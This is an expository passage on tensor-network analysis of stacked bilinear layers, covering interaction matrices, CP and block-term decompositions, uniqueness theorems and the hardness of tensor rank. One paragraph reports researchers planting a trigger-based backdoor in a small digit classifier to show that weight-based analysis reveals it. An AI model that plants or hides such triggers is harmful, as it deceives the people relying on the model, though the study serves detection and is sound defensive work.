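# Tensor-Network Analysis of Stacked Bilinear and Polynomial Layers

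## What a bilinear layer computes and what stacking does

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by matrices of weights learned in training, applies a nonlinear step, and passes the result on. In most networks the nonlinear step is a threshold or a smoothed version of one. A bilinear layer instead applies two linear maps to the same input, multiplies their outputs entry by entry, and sends the products through a third linear map. Each final output is a quadratic polynomial in the inputs. A stack of bilinear layers computes a polynomial of higher degree, and anyone who has the weights can work out its coefficients by algebra, without running the network.

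Those coefficients form a tensor, an array with several indices, and the stack stores it as a tensor network, in which many small tensors combine into one very large one. Physicists use tensor networks to describe quantum systems whose states are too large to write down. Since 2023, a few researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what algorithm a trained network runs, have applied the same tools to networks with bilinear layers. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, set out the basic algebra. For one layer, the algebra is short and completely describes what the layer computes, but difficulties arise when layers are stacked.

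### Tensors, contraction and diagrams

The order of a tensor is the number of indices it has. A single number has order 0, a vector v_i has order 1, and a matrix M_ij has order 2. An array A_ijk has order 3 and can be pictured as a stack of matrices, one for each value of i. Some texts, including the lecture notes *Hand-waving and Interpretive Dance* (Bridgeman and Chubb, 2016), use "rank" to mean order. This invites confusion because the rank of a matrix already means the number of its linearly independent rows, and tensors have a rank in that sense too.

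Contraction means summing over an index that two tensors share. Matrix multiplication is the familiar case:

(AB)_ij = Σ_r A_ir B_rj

The sum removes the index r and leaves i and j, so the result has order 2. In general, contracting one index of an order-n tensor with one index of an order-m tensor gives a tensor of order n + m − 2. For example, contracting two vectors gives a number, and contracting an order-3 tensor with a vector gives a matrix.

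With more than a few tensors the indices become hard to follow, and a picture does better. Roger Penrose introduced the usual notation in 1971, and Rakhshan and Rabusseau (2026), in *Tensor Cookbook*, rebuild much of tensor algebra in it. A tensor is a box with one wire for each index. A wire between two boxes stands for a contraction, and a wire with a loose end stands for an index that remains. The matrix product looks like this:

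```
i ──[ A ]── r ──[ B ]── j
```

A diagram of boxes joined by wires is a tensor network, and one with two loose wires represents a matrix. Each entry of the tensor a network represents corresponds to one choice of values on the loose wires. With those values fixed, the entry is a sum over all choices of values on the inner wires, where each term is the product of the matching entries of all the boxes. The inner wires need no names because only the connections matter. Bridgeman and Chubb illustrate this with the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Tr(AB) and Tr(BA) are equal because both are drawn as the same ring of two boxes.

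### The tensor of one bilinear layer

Let the input x have d entries. The layer has two matrices L and R, each with one row per hidden unit, and an output matrix D. It computes

y = D((Lx) ⊙ (Rx)),

where ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Hidden unit h multiplies Σ_j L_hj x_j by Σ_k R_hk x_k. Output i adds up the hidden units with weights D_ih:

y_i = Σ_h D_ih (Σ_j L_hj x_j)(Σ_k R_hk x_k) = Σ_jk (Σ_h D_ih L_hj R_hk) x_j x_k

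Everything in the last bracket comes from the weights and nothing from the input. It is the layer's third-order tensor:

A_ijk = Σ_h D_ih L_hj R_hk

The diagram has one new element, a dot where three wires meet. The dot is an order-3 tensor whose entries are 1 when all three indices are equal and 0 otherwise, and it computes the entry-by-entry product.

```
        i                     i
        |                     |
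      [ D ]                   |
        |                     |
        ●          =        [ A ]
       / \                   / \
   [ L ] [ R ]              j   k
     |     |
     j     k
```

The name "bilinear" comes from a version of the layer with two separate inputs. If L acted on a vector u and R on a vector v, the output would be linear in u for fixed v and linear in v for fixed u. The layer uses the same x for both inputs. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) treats this duplication as a separate step, a "cloning operator", and it is the only nonlinear step in the layer. The output is a linear function of the products x_j x_k.

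Now fix one output i. The remaining two indices form a matrix Q with Q_jk = A_ijk, and the formula above becomes

y_i = x^T Q x.

In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) call Q an interaction matrix because its entry at (j, k) measures how strongly inputs j and k jointly affect the output. Any weighted combination of outputs, with weights u_i, also has an interaction matrix, with entries Σ_i u_i A_ijk. In a classifier that answers true or false, for example, the useful combination is the "true" score minus the "false" score.

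Half of the information in Q is redundant. The entries Q_jk and Q_kj both multiply x_j x_k, so only their sum affects the output. To remove the redundancy, split Q into a symmetric part S = ½(Q + Q^T) and an antisymmetric part N = ½(Q − Q^T). The number x^T N x equals its own transpose, x^T N^T x, and since N^T = −N that is −x^T N x. A number equal to its own negative is zero. So x^T Q x = x^T S x for every x, and one can replace Q by S. For the whole layer this means

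A_ijk → ½ Σ_h D_ih (L_hj R_hk + R_hj L_hk).

A hidden unit that computes (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) shows the cancellation. Its row of L is (1, 1) and its row of R is (1, −1), so both rows of Q are (1, −1). The off-diagonal entries −1 and 1 cancel in S, which has 1 and −1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the unit computes x₁² − x₂².

Conversely, two layers that compute the same function have the same symmetrised tensor, because equal polynomials have equal coefficients. Their raw weights can still differ. Exchanging L and R, or doubling a row of L and halving the matching row of R, changes the matrices but not the function. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) conclude that comparing two layers by their weights makes sense only after symmetrisation. Symmetrisation is also useful in practice because a symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues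 and perpendicular eigenvectors, which Pearce and colleagues exploit.

### The constant input

So far every term has degree exactly two. Such a layer must output zero when the input is zero, and it cannot distinguish x from −x. The remedy is to append a constant, replacing x with (1, x₁, …, x_d) and numbering the new entry 0. The matrices L and R each gain a column, which plays the part of a bias. With a single input x and a hidden unit (x + 1)(x + 2) = x² + 3x + 2, the symmetrised interaction matrix is

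| | 1 | x |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2 | 3/2 |
| **x** | 3/2 | 1 |

The top-left entry of the matrix holds the constant term, the rest of the first row and column holds the linear term in two equal halves, and the remaining block holds the quadratic term. The linear terms come from the biases, because a bias in a bilinear layer also multiplies the other factor, while in an ordinary layer it only shifts a sum.

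Trained models vary in how much they need biases. Pearce and colleagues left biases out of most of their experiments and found no harm to performance. The exception was a puzzle in which a network had to label an image of a digit "true" if it closely resembled either a target image or that image's negative. This decision needs a threshold. Models without a bias relied instead on quadratic regularities in the training data, which generalised badly.

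### How this differs from a ReLU layer

The standard alternative is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. For example, a hidden unit might compute ReLU(a + b + c − 2), where a, b and c are each 1 if some feature (a meaningful direction in the input) is present and 0 if it is absent. The output is 1 when all three features are present and 0 otherwise, so the effect of a depends on both b and c. On these inputs the unit computes the three-way product abc, which no sum of pairwise, single and constant terms can match. A unit with a hundred such inputs can compute the product of all hundred in the same way.

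Sharkey explains the difference with what he calls a modifier vector. A ReLU layer equals m(x) ⊙ Wx, where the modifier m(x) is a vector of ones and zeros that switches hidden units on or off. In general, the only way to find m(x) is to run the layer and see which units are positive, which is circular if the aim is to explain the layer. In a bilinear layer, the modifier is Lx, a linear function of the input.

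The practical consequence appears when x is a combination of features, x = Σ_i a_i d_i, with directions d_i and strengths a_i. A bilinear layer's output is then

x^T Q x = Σ_ij a_i a_j (d_i^T Q d_j).

In a bilinear layer, the effect of one feature depends on which others are present, but this effect is a sum of separate contributions, one for each feature it interacts with. The weights alone determine the coefficient for each pair of features, so one can study the pairs one at a time and add up their contributions.

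### Two layers

Stacking bilinear layers ends this pairwise simplicity, as a network with two inputs already shows. Let the first layer compute

h₁ = x₁x₂ and h₂ = x₁² − x₂².

It needs two hidden units, x₁ times x₂ and (x₁ + x₂) times (x₁ − x₂), and D can be the identity. The symmetrised interaction matrix of h₁ has ½ in both off-diagonal places and zeros on the diagonal. That of h₂ is the matrix S found above. Let the second layer multiply the two results:

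y = h₁h₂ = x₁³x₂ − x₁x₂³

With x = (2, 1), the first layer gives 2 and 3, the second gives 6, and the polynomial also gives 8 − 2 = 6.

The output now has degree four, so its coefficients need a tensor with four input indices. (The fifth index, for the output, has only one value and can go.) Call the first layer's tensor A and the second layer's tensor B, where B has ½ at (1, 2) and at (2, 1) because it too is symmetrised. Each of the second layer's two inputs is an output of the first layer, which gives

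T_jklm = Σ_ab B_ab A_ajk A_blm.

As a diagram this is a tree, with the first-layer tensor appearing twice:

```
              y
              |
            [ B ]
           /     \
        a /       \ b
      [ A ]       [ A ]
      /   \       /   \
     j     k     l     m
     |     |     |     |
     x     x     x     x
```

The two boxes marked A hold the same numbers, so any change to the first layer changes both. Running the network computes h₁ and h₂ once and reuses them in the second layer, without ever building this tree. The unrolled form is for analysis. Every operation in it is a contraction, and one can do contractions in any convenient order, not just from input to output.

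Here is T in full, with a row for each pair (j, k) and a column for each pair (l, m):

| | 1,1 | 1,2 | 2,1 | 2,2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1,1** | 0 | ¼ | ¼ | 0 |
| **1,2** | ¼ | 0 | 0 | −¼ |
| **2,1** | ¼ | 0 | 0 | −¼ |
| **2,2** | 0 | −¼ | −¼ | 0 |

Four entries have three 1s and one 2 among their indices. Each multiplies x₁³x₂, and they sum to its coefficient, 1. The four entries with one 1 and three 2s sum to −1, the coefficient of x₁x₂³. Neither coefficient can be read from either layer alone, because the first layer contains no cubes and the second contains only a single product.

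This particular T happens to be unchanged under every reordering of its four indices. If the second layer had computed h₁² = x₁²x₂², the same procedure would have put ¼ at (1, 2, 1, 2) and 0 at (1, 1, 2, 2), although both entries multiply the same product of inputs. Averaging over all 24 orderings would make the two entries equal, but Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues point out that this kind of averaging destroys the tree structure, so they only symmetrise each layer separately. T also doesn't determine the layers beneath it. For example, doubling h₁ and halving the weight that the second layer gives it changes both small tensors but leaves T the same.

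A bilinear layer multiplies pairs of its inputs, so if those inputs are polynomials of degree n, its outputs have degree 2n. The original input has degree 1, so L layers give degree 2^L. Without a constant input, every term has exactly that degree. Dooms and colleagues regard this as a handicap because real problems often depend on low-degree terms, so they append a constant 1, which allows every degree up to 2^L. The constant also lets a layer pass an input x_j on unchanged, as 1 times x_j.

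Three layers thus produce terms in which eight inputs interact, and for a thousand inputs the full tensor would have 10^24 entries per output. The tree stores the same information in three small tensors. It is therefore easy to get an exact formula for a deep network, but finding out what the formula contains without writing out the full tensor takes other methods.

### What breaks the polynomial form

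Most language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in a text, and MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons) then transform each position separately. Replacing the MLP with a bilinear layer is a small change, since many current models already use a gated layer called SwiGLU, which differs from a bilinear layer only by a smooth gating function on one of the two factors. Pearce and colleagues compared the two in six-layer transformers with about 30 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. After the same number of passes through the data, the bilinear model had a loss of 1.337 and the SwiGLU model 1.321. The SwiGLU model needed 6% fewer passes to reach the bilinear model's loss. After equal training time, the gap was only 0.001. They also gradually removed the gating function from TinyLlama, an already trained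 model with 1.1 billion parameters, during further training on 400 million tokens. Its loss ended up about 0.05 higher than after the same further training with the gating function kept.

Attention is the larger obstacle. It computes a score for each pair of positions by multiplying a "query" from one with a "key" from the other, which is polynomial. Softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their total, and neither operation is polynomial. Sharkey's 2023 note left softmax in place and treated the resulting attention weights as given numbers in its formulas. Later work replaces softmax with the entry-by-entry product of two score patterns. Each pattern has degree two, so their product has degree four, and multiplying by the content being moved brings an attention layer to degree five.

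*Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* (Riggs, 2026) measured the performance penalty in models of about 500 million parameters trained on web text. The version with bilinear MLPs and bilinear attention needed roughly 4% more batches of data to reach the same loss, almost entirely because of the attention. It also had about 10% more parameters. Smaller models did much worse, which Riggs attributes to settings tuned for softmax at that size. He estimates that bilinear attention could be anywhere from 15% worse than softmax attention to 10% better. A softmax at the end of a network, where it turns final scores into probabilities, leaves the polynomial unchanged because the polynomial is already complete by then.

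Normalisation is harder to do without. Doubling the input of a four-layer bilinear stack with no constant multiplies the output by 2^16, or 65,536, so training needs a way to keep the numbers in range. The usual methods divide each vector by its own length, which introduces a square root and a quotient. Dooms and colleagues instead divide by an average over many examples. After training, that average is a fixed number, which they absorb into a neighbouring matrix. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues normalise only once in their language model, just before the final output map, dividing a whole sequence by a single number computed from its first token. Riggs kept a standard normalisation that he says can be treated as a tensor network. He also normalised queries and keys, which can't be treated that way, so a small part of his models falls outside the theory.

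### Why read the weights

Researchers accept these restrictions because the more common approach depends on data. It records a network's activations, the intermediate values that arise on particular inputs, and looks for patterns in them. A popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, which approximates each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Pearce and colleagues object that this shows which features are present but not how the weights produced them or what they do later in the network. Researchers can use gradients to approximate these missing relationships, but there is little guarantee that the results hold beyond the data used to compute them.

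Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a small bilinear network to read house numbers, then added a backdoor in a later phase of training by stamping a small black diamond on 10% of the training images and labelling them all as nines. The network then classified stamped images as nines 96% of the time, while its accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81%. Tests on clean images alone would have given no reason to suspect the backdoor, but the tensor covers every possible input, including stamped images.

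A description based on weights alone covers every possible input, including those that never occur in practice. A large coefficient may belong to a combination of inputs that never occurs, and one cannot tell this from the weights alone. Sharkey noted in 2023 that the strongest directions in a layer's weights need not be the strongest in its outputs, because the outputs also depend on the data. Pearce and colleagues met a related limit in their language models. Their method starts from a meaningful output direction. In a one-layer classifier, the classes provide these directions. The middle of a deep network has no such classes, so they took the directions from sparse autoencoders they had trained on activations.

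## Splitting a tensor into rank-one terms, and when the answer is unique (1927 to 2008)

The weights of a bilinear layer already split its tensor into rank-one terms. In A_ijk = Σ_h D_ih L_hj R_hk, each hidden unit h contributes one term, the outer product of a column of D, a row of L and a row of R. If a different set of units would give the same tensor, that set is as good a candidate for the parts of the layer's mechanism as the one training found. Psychologists faced a version of this problem decades before anyone trained a bilinear layer, and much of the relevant mathematics comes from them.

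### The CP decomposition

A third-order tensor has rank one if it is an outer product of three vectors, so that T_ijk = a_i b_j c_k for all i, j and k. The CP decomposition writes a tensor as a sum of R such terms (R is a number here, not a weight matrix):

T_ijk = Σ_r a_ir b_jr c_kr

The vectors belonging to one index form the columns of a factor matrix, giving three factor matrices, A, B and C. The CP rank of T is the smallest R for which such a sum exists. For a bilinear layer with H hidden units, the factor matrices are D and the transposes of L and R, and the rank is at most H. The rank is below H if, for example, two units have identical rows in both L and R, because they can merge into one.

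Hitchcock (1927) introduced the idea of splitting a tensor into rank-one terms in *The Expression of a Tensor or a Polyadic*, but few people took it up. Kolda and Bader's 2009 survey, *Tensor Decompositions and Applications*, lists four later names for it. Two date from 1970, when two groups in psychometrics (the statistics of psychological measurement) arrived at the idea separately. J. Douglas Carroll and Jih-Jie Chang called it CANDECOMP, for canonical decomposition. According to a Psychometric Society account, they credited Herman Wold, who had suggested the three-way model in 1966. Harshman (1970), in *Foundations of the PARAFAC Procedure*, called it PARAFAC, for parallel factors. The abbreviation CP stands for CANDECOMP/PARAFAC.

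Both groups computed the decomposition by alternating least squares, which is still the usual method. It holds two of the factor matrices fixed, solves for the third by ordinary linear regression, and repeats this for each matrix in turn until the fit stops improving. Kolda and Bader warn that it can stop at a poor solution and that the result can depend heavily on the starting point.

### Why matrices rotate and tensors often do not

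Harshman wanted the third index in order to escape a problem with matrices. Suppose a table X records how a group of people scored on a set of tests. Factor analysis explains the table as X = AB^T, where A holds each person's strength on a few underlying factors and B holds how much each test depends on each factor. But for any invertible matrix W,

AB^T = (AW)(W⁻¹B^T),

so AW and its partner fit the table exactly as well as A and B. The singular value decomposition avoids this only by adding requirements: the factors must be perpendicular, and their strengths must be distinct. Nothing says that real causes are perpendicular.

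The same test scores could thus support either a theory of intelligence with one general factor plus specific skills or a theory with several correlated abilities. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone had called the search for a unique answer "an illusory hunt for absolutes". Harshman disagreed because the two theories lead to different predictions, such as which abilities a brain injury would disrupt together. He saw the ambiguity as a weakness of the mathematical model.

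His remedy built on a 1944 idea of Raymond Cattell's. Let the same people take the same tests on several occasions, with each factor mattering more on some occasions than on others. The table for occasion k is then

X_k = A diag(c_k) B^T,

where c_k lists the strengths of the factors on that occasion. Inserting W as before turns the middle matrix into W⁻¹ diag(c_k) W, and for the new factors to have the same form this has to be diagonal for every k at once. If A and B have independent columns and no two factors rise and fall in proportion, the only matrices W that manage it are those that reorder and rescale the factors.

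In a bilinear layer, the outputs correspond to occasions. Before symmetrisation, the interaction matrix of output i is L^T diag(D_i) R, where D_i is row i of D. The units between two successive linear maps can be rotated without changing the combined map, but the entry-by-entry product in a bilinear layer normally prevents this.

Harshman tried the method on recordings of 11 people saying 8 vowels, measuring four frequencies for each. Three factors fit the data to within roughly 5%, and they resembled the three dimensions that phoneticians had already proposed on other grounds, such as how open the mouth is. These results are encouraging, but the computation had not fully converged after 500 seconds on a mainframe. Two of the factors also varied almost in step across speakers, with a correlation of 0.90, which is close to the case where uniqueness fails.

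### Jennrich's algorithm on a small layer

The 1970 paper also contains the first uniqueness theorem for CP, which Harshman credits to the statistician Robert Jennrich. The theorem guarantees that the decomposition is unique, up to the order of the terms and the scaling of vectors within each term, if all three factor matrices have rank R. The method now known as Jennrich's algorithm finds the terms by diagonalising two slices of the tensor simultaneously.

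Take a layer with two inputs, two outputs, and the hidden units x₁(x₁ + x₂) and (x₁ + x₂)x₂. The first output is the sum of the two units. The second is twice the first unit plus three times the second. The rows of L are (1, 0) and (1, 1), the rows of R are (1, 1) and (0, 1), and the unsymmetrised interaction matrices are

```
M₁ = | 1  2 |        M₂ = | 2  5 |
     | 0  1 |             | 0  3 |
```

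Suppose we have only these two matrices, which together are a 2 × 2 × 2 tensor, and want the units back.

1. Compute M₂M₁⁻¹. Since M₁ = L^T diag(D₁) R and M₂ = L^T diag(D₂) R, the matrix R cancels and leaves L^T diag(D₂/D₁) (L^T)⁻¹. The eigenvectors of this product are therefore the rows of L, and its eigenvalues are the ratios of each unit's two output weights. Here the product has rows (2, 1) and (0, 3). Its eigenvalue 2 has eigenvector (1, 0), and its eigenvalue 3 has eigenvector (1, 1).

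2. Compute the transpose of M₁⁻¹M₂, in which L cancels instead. Its rows are (2, 0) and (−1, 3). The eigenvalue 2 now has eigenvector (1, 1), and the eigenvalue 3 has (0, 1). These are the rows of R.

3. Match the two lists by eigenvalue. The eigenvalue 2 pairs (1, 0) with (1, 1), which gives x₁(x₁ + x₂). The eigenvalue 3 pairs (1, 1) with (0, 1), which gives (x₁ + x₂)x₂.

4. With the units known, their output weights follow from linear equations: 1 and 1 for the first output, 2 and 3 for the second.

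If a tensor has more than two slices, the method first forms two random linear combinations of the slices and uses those instead.

Not every 2 × 2 × 2 tensor splits this way. Kolda and Bader give an example in which M₁ is the identity and M₂ has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The eigenvalues are i and −i, so the tensor has rank 2 over the complex numbers but rank 3 over the reals. If the entries are drawn at random from a normal distribution, about 79% of 2 × 2 × 2 tensors have real rank 2 and the rest have real rank 3.

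The algorithm also fails if two units have the same ratio of output weights, and it is very sensitive to small errors if the ratios are nearly equal. If the weight 3 in the example is changed to 2.01, the product in step 1 has rows (2, 0.01) and (0, 2.01), and its eigenvectors are still (1, 0) and (1, 1). But an error that changes the bottom-left 0 to 0.01 rotates the first eigenvector by 32 degrees. The exact theorem holds for any gap between the ratios, however small, so it doesn't reveal this sensitivity.

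Harshman (1972), in *Determination and Proof of Minimum Uniqueness Conditions for PARAFAC1*, then looked for weaker conditions. In the relaxed version of Jennrich's theorem, two of the factor matrices need rank equal to the number of terms, and the third only needs to have no two parallel columns. For a layer with d inputs, the algorithm's two full-rank matrices would be L and R. Each has only d columns, so its rank is at most d, and the algorithm covers at most d hidden units.

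### Kruskal's condition

In 1977 the mathematician Joseph Kruskal got past that limit with a finer measure of independence. The k-rank of a matrix is the largest number k such that every set of k columns is linearly independent. For ordinary rank, only one set of k columns has to be independent. If the columns are three vectors in a plane, no two of them parallel, the rank and k-rank are both 2. Adding a copy of one of those columns leaves the rank at 2 but lowers the k-rank to 1.

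Kruskal proved that a decomposition into R terms is unique, and that R is the rank of the tensor, whenever

k_A + k_B + k_C ≥ 2R + 2.

*Border rank=rank for Kruskal tensors and a Kruskal's theorem for skew decompositions* (2026) gives a geometric proof of Kruskal's theorem for general tensors, and its idea can be applied to a bilinear layer. Let f be a vector of weights on the outputs, and let d_h be the column of D for unit h. The weighted sum of the outputs has the interaction matrix Σ_h (f·d_h) l_h r_h^T. Its rank is unusually low when f is perpendicular to many of the d_h, since those units drop out. The tensor alone determines which f give a low rank, so any other set of units that produces the same tensor must give low ranks for the same f. If the k-ranks are large enough, this is possible only if the other set has the same output vectors.

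Weights are generic if they behave like random draws from a continuous distribution, where coincidences such as parallel columns have probability zero. For generic weights with d inputs, d outputs and H ≥ d hidden units, all three k-ranks equal d. The condition then becomes 3d ≥ 2H + 2, or H ≤ 1.5d − 1, which is the same limit that *Kruskal's theorem* (2009) gives for general tensors.

Actual language models are wider than that. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, trained a one-layer bilinear transformer on children's stories with d = 1,024 and 3,072 hidden units. At that width, Kruskal's condition guarantees uniqueness only up to 1,535 hidden units. Transformers commonly use four hidden units per dimension, but they used three to offset the extra weight matrix in a bilinear layer. Their one-layer digit classifier would meet the condition if its weights were generic.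 It had 300 hidden units, an internal width of 300 and 10 output classes, so the k-ranks would add up to 610, just above the required 602.

### Larger ranks

Kruskal's condition is sufficient for uniqueness, but *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2009) notes that it is not necessary in general. According to Kolda and Bader, it is necessary only for tensors of rank 2 or 3. A layer whose tensor has higher rank may therefore fail the test and still have a unique decomposition. For generic tensors, decompositions remain unique up to a much higher rank than Kruskal's condition guarantees.

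Some later results require one side of the tensor to be long. Domanov and De Lathauwer (2018), in *On uniqueness and computation of the decomposition of a tensor*, show that a generic I × J × K tensor has a unique decomposition into R rank-one terms if I ≥ R and (J − 1)(K − 1) ≥ R. The second condition is very easy to meet, but the first requires at least as many outputs as hidden units, and the language model above has a third as many. For tensors with three equal sides of length d, Luca Chiantini and Giorgio Ottaviani used algebraic geometry to prove in 2012 that generic decompositions are unique up to (d + 1)²/16 terms. At d = 1,024 this limit is 65,664 terms, more than twenty times the width of the language model.

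Proving that a decomposition is unique doesn't provide a way to compute it. Domanov and De Lathauwer give the example of an 8 × 8 × 50 tensor in which every term has rank one except the last, which is slightly larger. Their theorems guarantee a unique decomposition for up to 48 terms, but they guarantee that an eigenvalue method can compute it only for up to 39. *Canonical polyadic decomposition of third-order tensors* (2013) gives algebraic algorithms that work under conditions milder than Kruskal's, but these are impractical for wide layers. *On the Uniqueness of the Canonical Polyadic Decomposition of third-order tensors* (Domanov and De Lathauwer, 2013) formulates the conditions in this line of work using every m × m subdeterminant of the factor matrices, with m = R − d + 2 for generic weights. For R = 1,535 units and d = 1,024, m is 513, and the number of subdeterminants has hundreds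 of digits. Sidiropoulos, De Lathauwer and colleagues (2016), who count uniqueness among the main attractions of tensors, stress that even finding the rank of a given tensor is NP-hard.

The generic theorems also assume an exact tensor and don't bound how far the terms can move if noise changes it slightly. *A generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2021) points to a robust form of Kruskal's theorem from 2014, but Kruskal's theorem has the lower limit on the number of terms. Applying the generic theorems to trained weights also assumes that those weights are generic. Training doesn't draw weights at random, and it may well favour coincidences that would almost never occur in a random draw, such as two units that share a vector.

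### What symmetrisation changes

There is a more basic problem with applying any of this to a bilinear layer. Someone who has the raw tensor usually has D, L and R as well, and doesn't need a theorem to recover them. The interesting question is whether the function that the layer computes determines its hidden units. The function fixes only the symmetrised tensor, in which unit h contributes d_h times the matrix

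½(l_h r_h^T + r_h l_h^T).

The small layer above shows how much difference this makes. Its outputs are

y₁ = x₁(x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ + x₂)x₂ = (x₁ + x₂)²

y₂ = 2x₁(x₁ + x₂) + 3(x₁ + x₂)x₂ = (x₁ + x₂)(2x₁ + 3x₂).

A layer with hidden units (x₁ + x₂)² and (x₁ + x₂)(2x₁ + 3x₂), each feeding one output, therefore computes the same function. Jennrich's algorithm recovered the original units without ambiguity only because it used the antisymmetric parts of M₁ and M₂, which have no effect on any output. So a uniqueness theorem for the raw tensor does not guarantee that the layer's function determines its hidden units.

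Kruskal's theorem cannot be applied to the symmetrised tensor instead, because its condition fails at every layer width. Each unit now needs two rank-one terms, one for l_h r_h^T and one for r_h l_h^T, so there are 2H terms in all. Both terms of a unit have the same output vector, so the output factor matrix contains every column twice and its k-rank is 1. The other two k-ranks are at most 2H each, so the three sum to at most 4H + 1, while the condition requires at least 4H + 2.

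A better theorem wouldn't help, because the decomposition really isn't unique. Domanov and De Lathauwer list a k-rank of at least 2 in every factor matrix among the necessary conditions. The unit (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) makes the ambiguity visible. As a difference of two squares, it equals

x₁² − x₂² = (5x₁ + 4x₂)²/9 − (4x₁ + 5x₂)²/9,

and there are infinitely many other ways to write it. This is also why the results for tensors with symmetric slices, which Domanov and De Lathauwer (2014) treat alongside the general case, don't settle the matter. Those results use terms built from a single repeated vector. They suit a layer whose units compute squares, but a product unit takes two squares with the same output vector.

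Yet the product itself is unambiguous. Factor the right-hand side above as a difference of squares, and the result is again (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂). Polynomials factor uniquely, so if a quadratic is a product of two linear functions, those functions are fixed up to their order and a scale that can move from one to the other. Finding them is easy. If l and r are not parallel, the unit's symmetric matrix has one positive eigenvalue λ and one negative eigenvalue −μ, with unit eigenvectors u and v, and

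(l·x)(r·x) = (√λ u·x + √μ v·x)(√λ u·x − √μ v·x).

So the sensible thing to look for is the whole rank-2 matrix of each unit, leaving it in one piece until the end.

### Block terms

De Lathauwer (2008), in *Decompositions of a Higher-Order Tensor in Block Terms*, introduced decompositions with larger pieces of this kind. The one that fits a bilinear layer writes the tensor as

T_ijk = Σ_r a_ir (E_r)_jk,

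where each a_r is a vector and each E_r is a matrix of rank L_r. Its name, LL1, refers to a term having rank L when unfolded along either of two indices and rank 1 along the third. (Unfolding groups the indices of a tensor so that it becomes a matrix.) Tensorlab's *Decomposition in multilinear rank-(L_r,L_r,1) terms*, part of the documentation of a software package, shows how to rewrite it as a CP decomposition with ΣL_r terms. In that form it has the repeated columns that defeated Kruskal's condition, but LL1 asks only for the blocks to be unique and not for the terms inside them. For a bilinear layer, a_h is the output vector d_h, E_h is the symmetric matrix of unit h, and L is 2.

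Two of De Lathauwer's uniqueness conditions, as Domanov and De Lathauwer restate them, translate directly. The simpler one applies if no two output vectors are parallel and all the vectors l₁, r₁, l₂, r₂ and so on are linearly independent. There are 2H of these vectors, so the layer can have at most d/2 hidden units. Jennrich's algorithm then recovers the blocks with almost no change. For example, a layer with four inputs might have the units x₁x₂ and x₃x₄, with output weights 1 and 1 for the first output and 2 and 3 for the second. After symmetrisation, M₂M₁⁻¹ is diagonal with entries 2, 2, 3, 3. Each eigenvalue appears twice, and its eigenvectors span the plane containing the corresponding unit's l and r. The number of repeats gives the block size, so the block sizes don't have to be specified beforehand.

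The second condition resembles Kruskal's. Let B hold the pairs (l_h, r_h) as blocks of two columns, and let C hold the same pairs in reverse order. The k'-rank of such a matrix is the largest number k' such that any k' blocks together have linearly independent columns. If

k_D + k'_B + k'_C ≥ 2H + 2,

the output vectors are unique, and if the columns of D are also linearly independent, so are the blocks. With generic weights and an even width d, both k'-ranks are d/2 once there are that many units. For H up to d, the k-rank of D is H, so the condition becomes H ≤ d − 2.

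| What is unique | Condition | Hidden units allowed | For d = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of the raw tensor | Jennrich's algorithm applies | d | 1,024 |
| Terms of the raw tensor | Kruskal's condition | 1.5d − 1 | 1,535 |
| Terms of the raw tensor | Generic result of 2012 | (d + 1)²/16 | 65,664 |
| Units, given only the function | All input vectors independent | d/2 | 512 |
| Units, given only the function | k'-rank condition | d − 2 | 1,022 |

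The language model's 3,072 units exceed both limits for the function, but that doesn't show they are ambiguous. The symmetrised tensor has about 537 million independent entries and the units have only about 9.4 million free parameters, so there are far more equations than unknowns, though this count can't prove uniqueness. The generic LL1 theorems of Domanov and De Lathauwer don't prove it either, because they apply to B and C drawn independently at random. In a symmetrised layer, C is a rearrangement of B, and a generic theorem may not cover such a special case.

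*On partial and generic uniqueness of block term tensor decompositions* (2013) gives a new proof of another of De Lathauwer's criteria, an exact test for narrower layers that applies when the output vectors are linearly independent. If all blocks have the same rank L, the decomposition is unique exactly when every mixture of two or more blocks has rank greater than L, because a mixture of lower or equal rank could itself serve as a block. In the two-input example, every matrix has rank at most 2, so any mixture could serve as a block and the units are not unique. With x₁x₂ and x₃x₄, every mixture of the two has rank 4, so the units are unique.

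The test also detects an ambiguity that adding inputs doesn't remove. The units x₁x₂ and x₁x₃ share a factor, so any mixture of them is x₁ times a combination of x₂ and x₃, which again has rank 2. The units x₁(x₂ + x₃) and x₁(x₂ − x₃) could therefore replace them. Units with random weights never share a factor exactly, but units in a layer with a constant input can share the constant. For example, the layer passes x₂ and x₃ through unchanged by computing 1·x₂ and 1·x₃. Together such units form a linear map, and they can be rotated as freely as the factors in a table of test scores.

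## Why tensor rank is hard to compute and to approximate (1990 to 2013)

Even when a decomposition is unique, one still has to find its terms, and usually their number. A computer can find the rank of a matrix quickly, but nobody knows a fast general method for third-order tensors. Håstad's *Tensor Rank is NP-complete* (1990) gave a strong reason to think none exists.

Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a third-order tensor of rational numbers has rank at most r. This means that a quick method for deciding it would give a quick method for every problem in NP, the class of problems for which one can check a proposed solution quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Here "quick" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

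### A logic puzzle turned into a tensor

His proof starts from 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. Given n true-or-false variables and m clauses, the problem is to decide whether some assignment of the variables satisfies every clause. Each clause lists three conditions, such as "x₁ is true" or "x₂ is false", and is satisfied when at least one of them holds. Håstad turns the clauses into a stack of matrices with entries 0, 1 and −1, built so that any sufficiently short decomposition of the stack gives a satisfying assignment.

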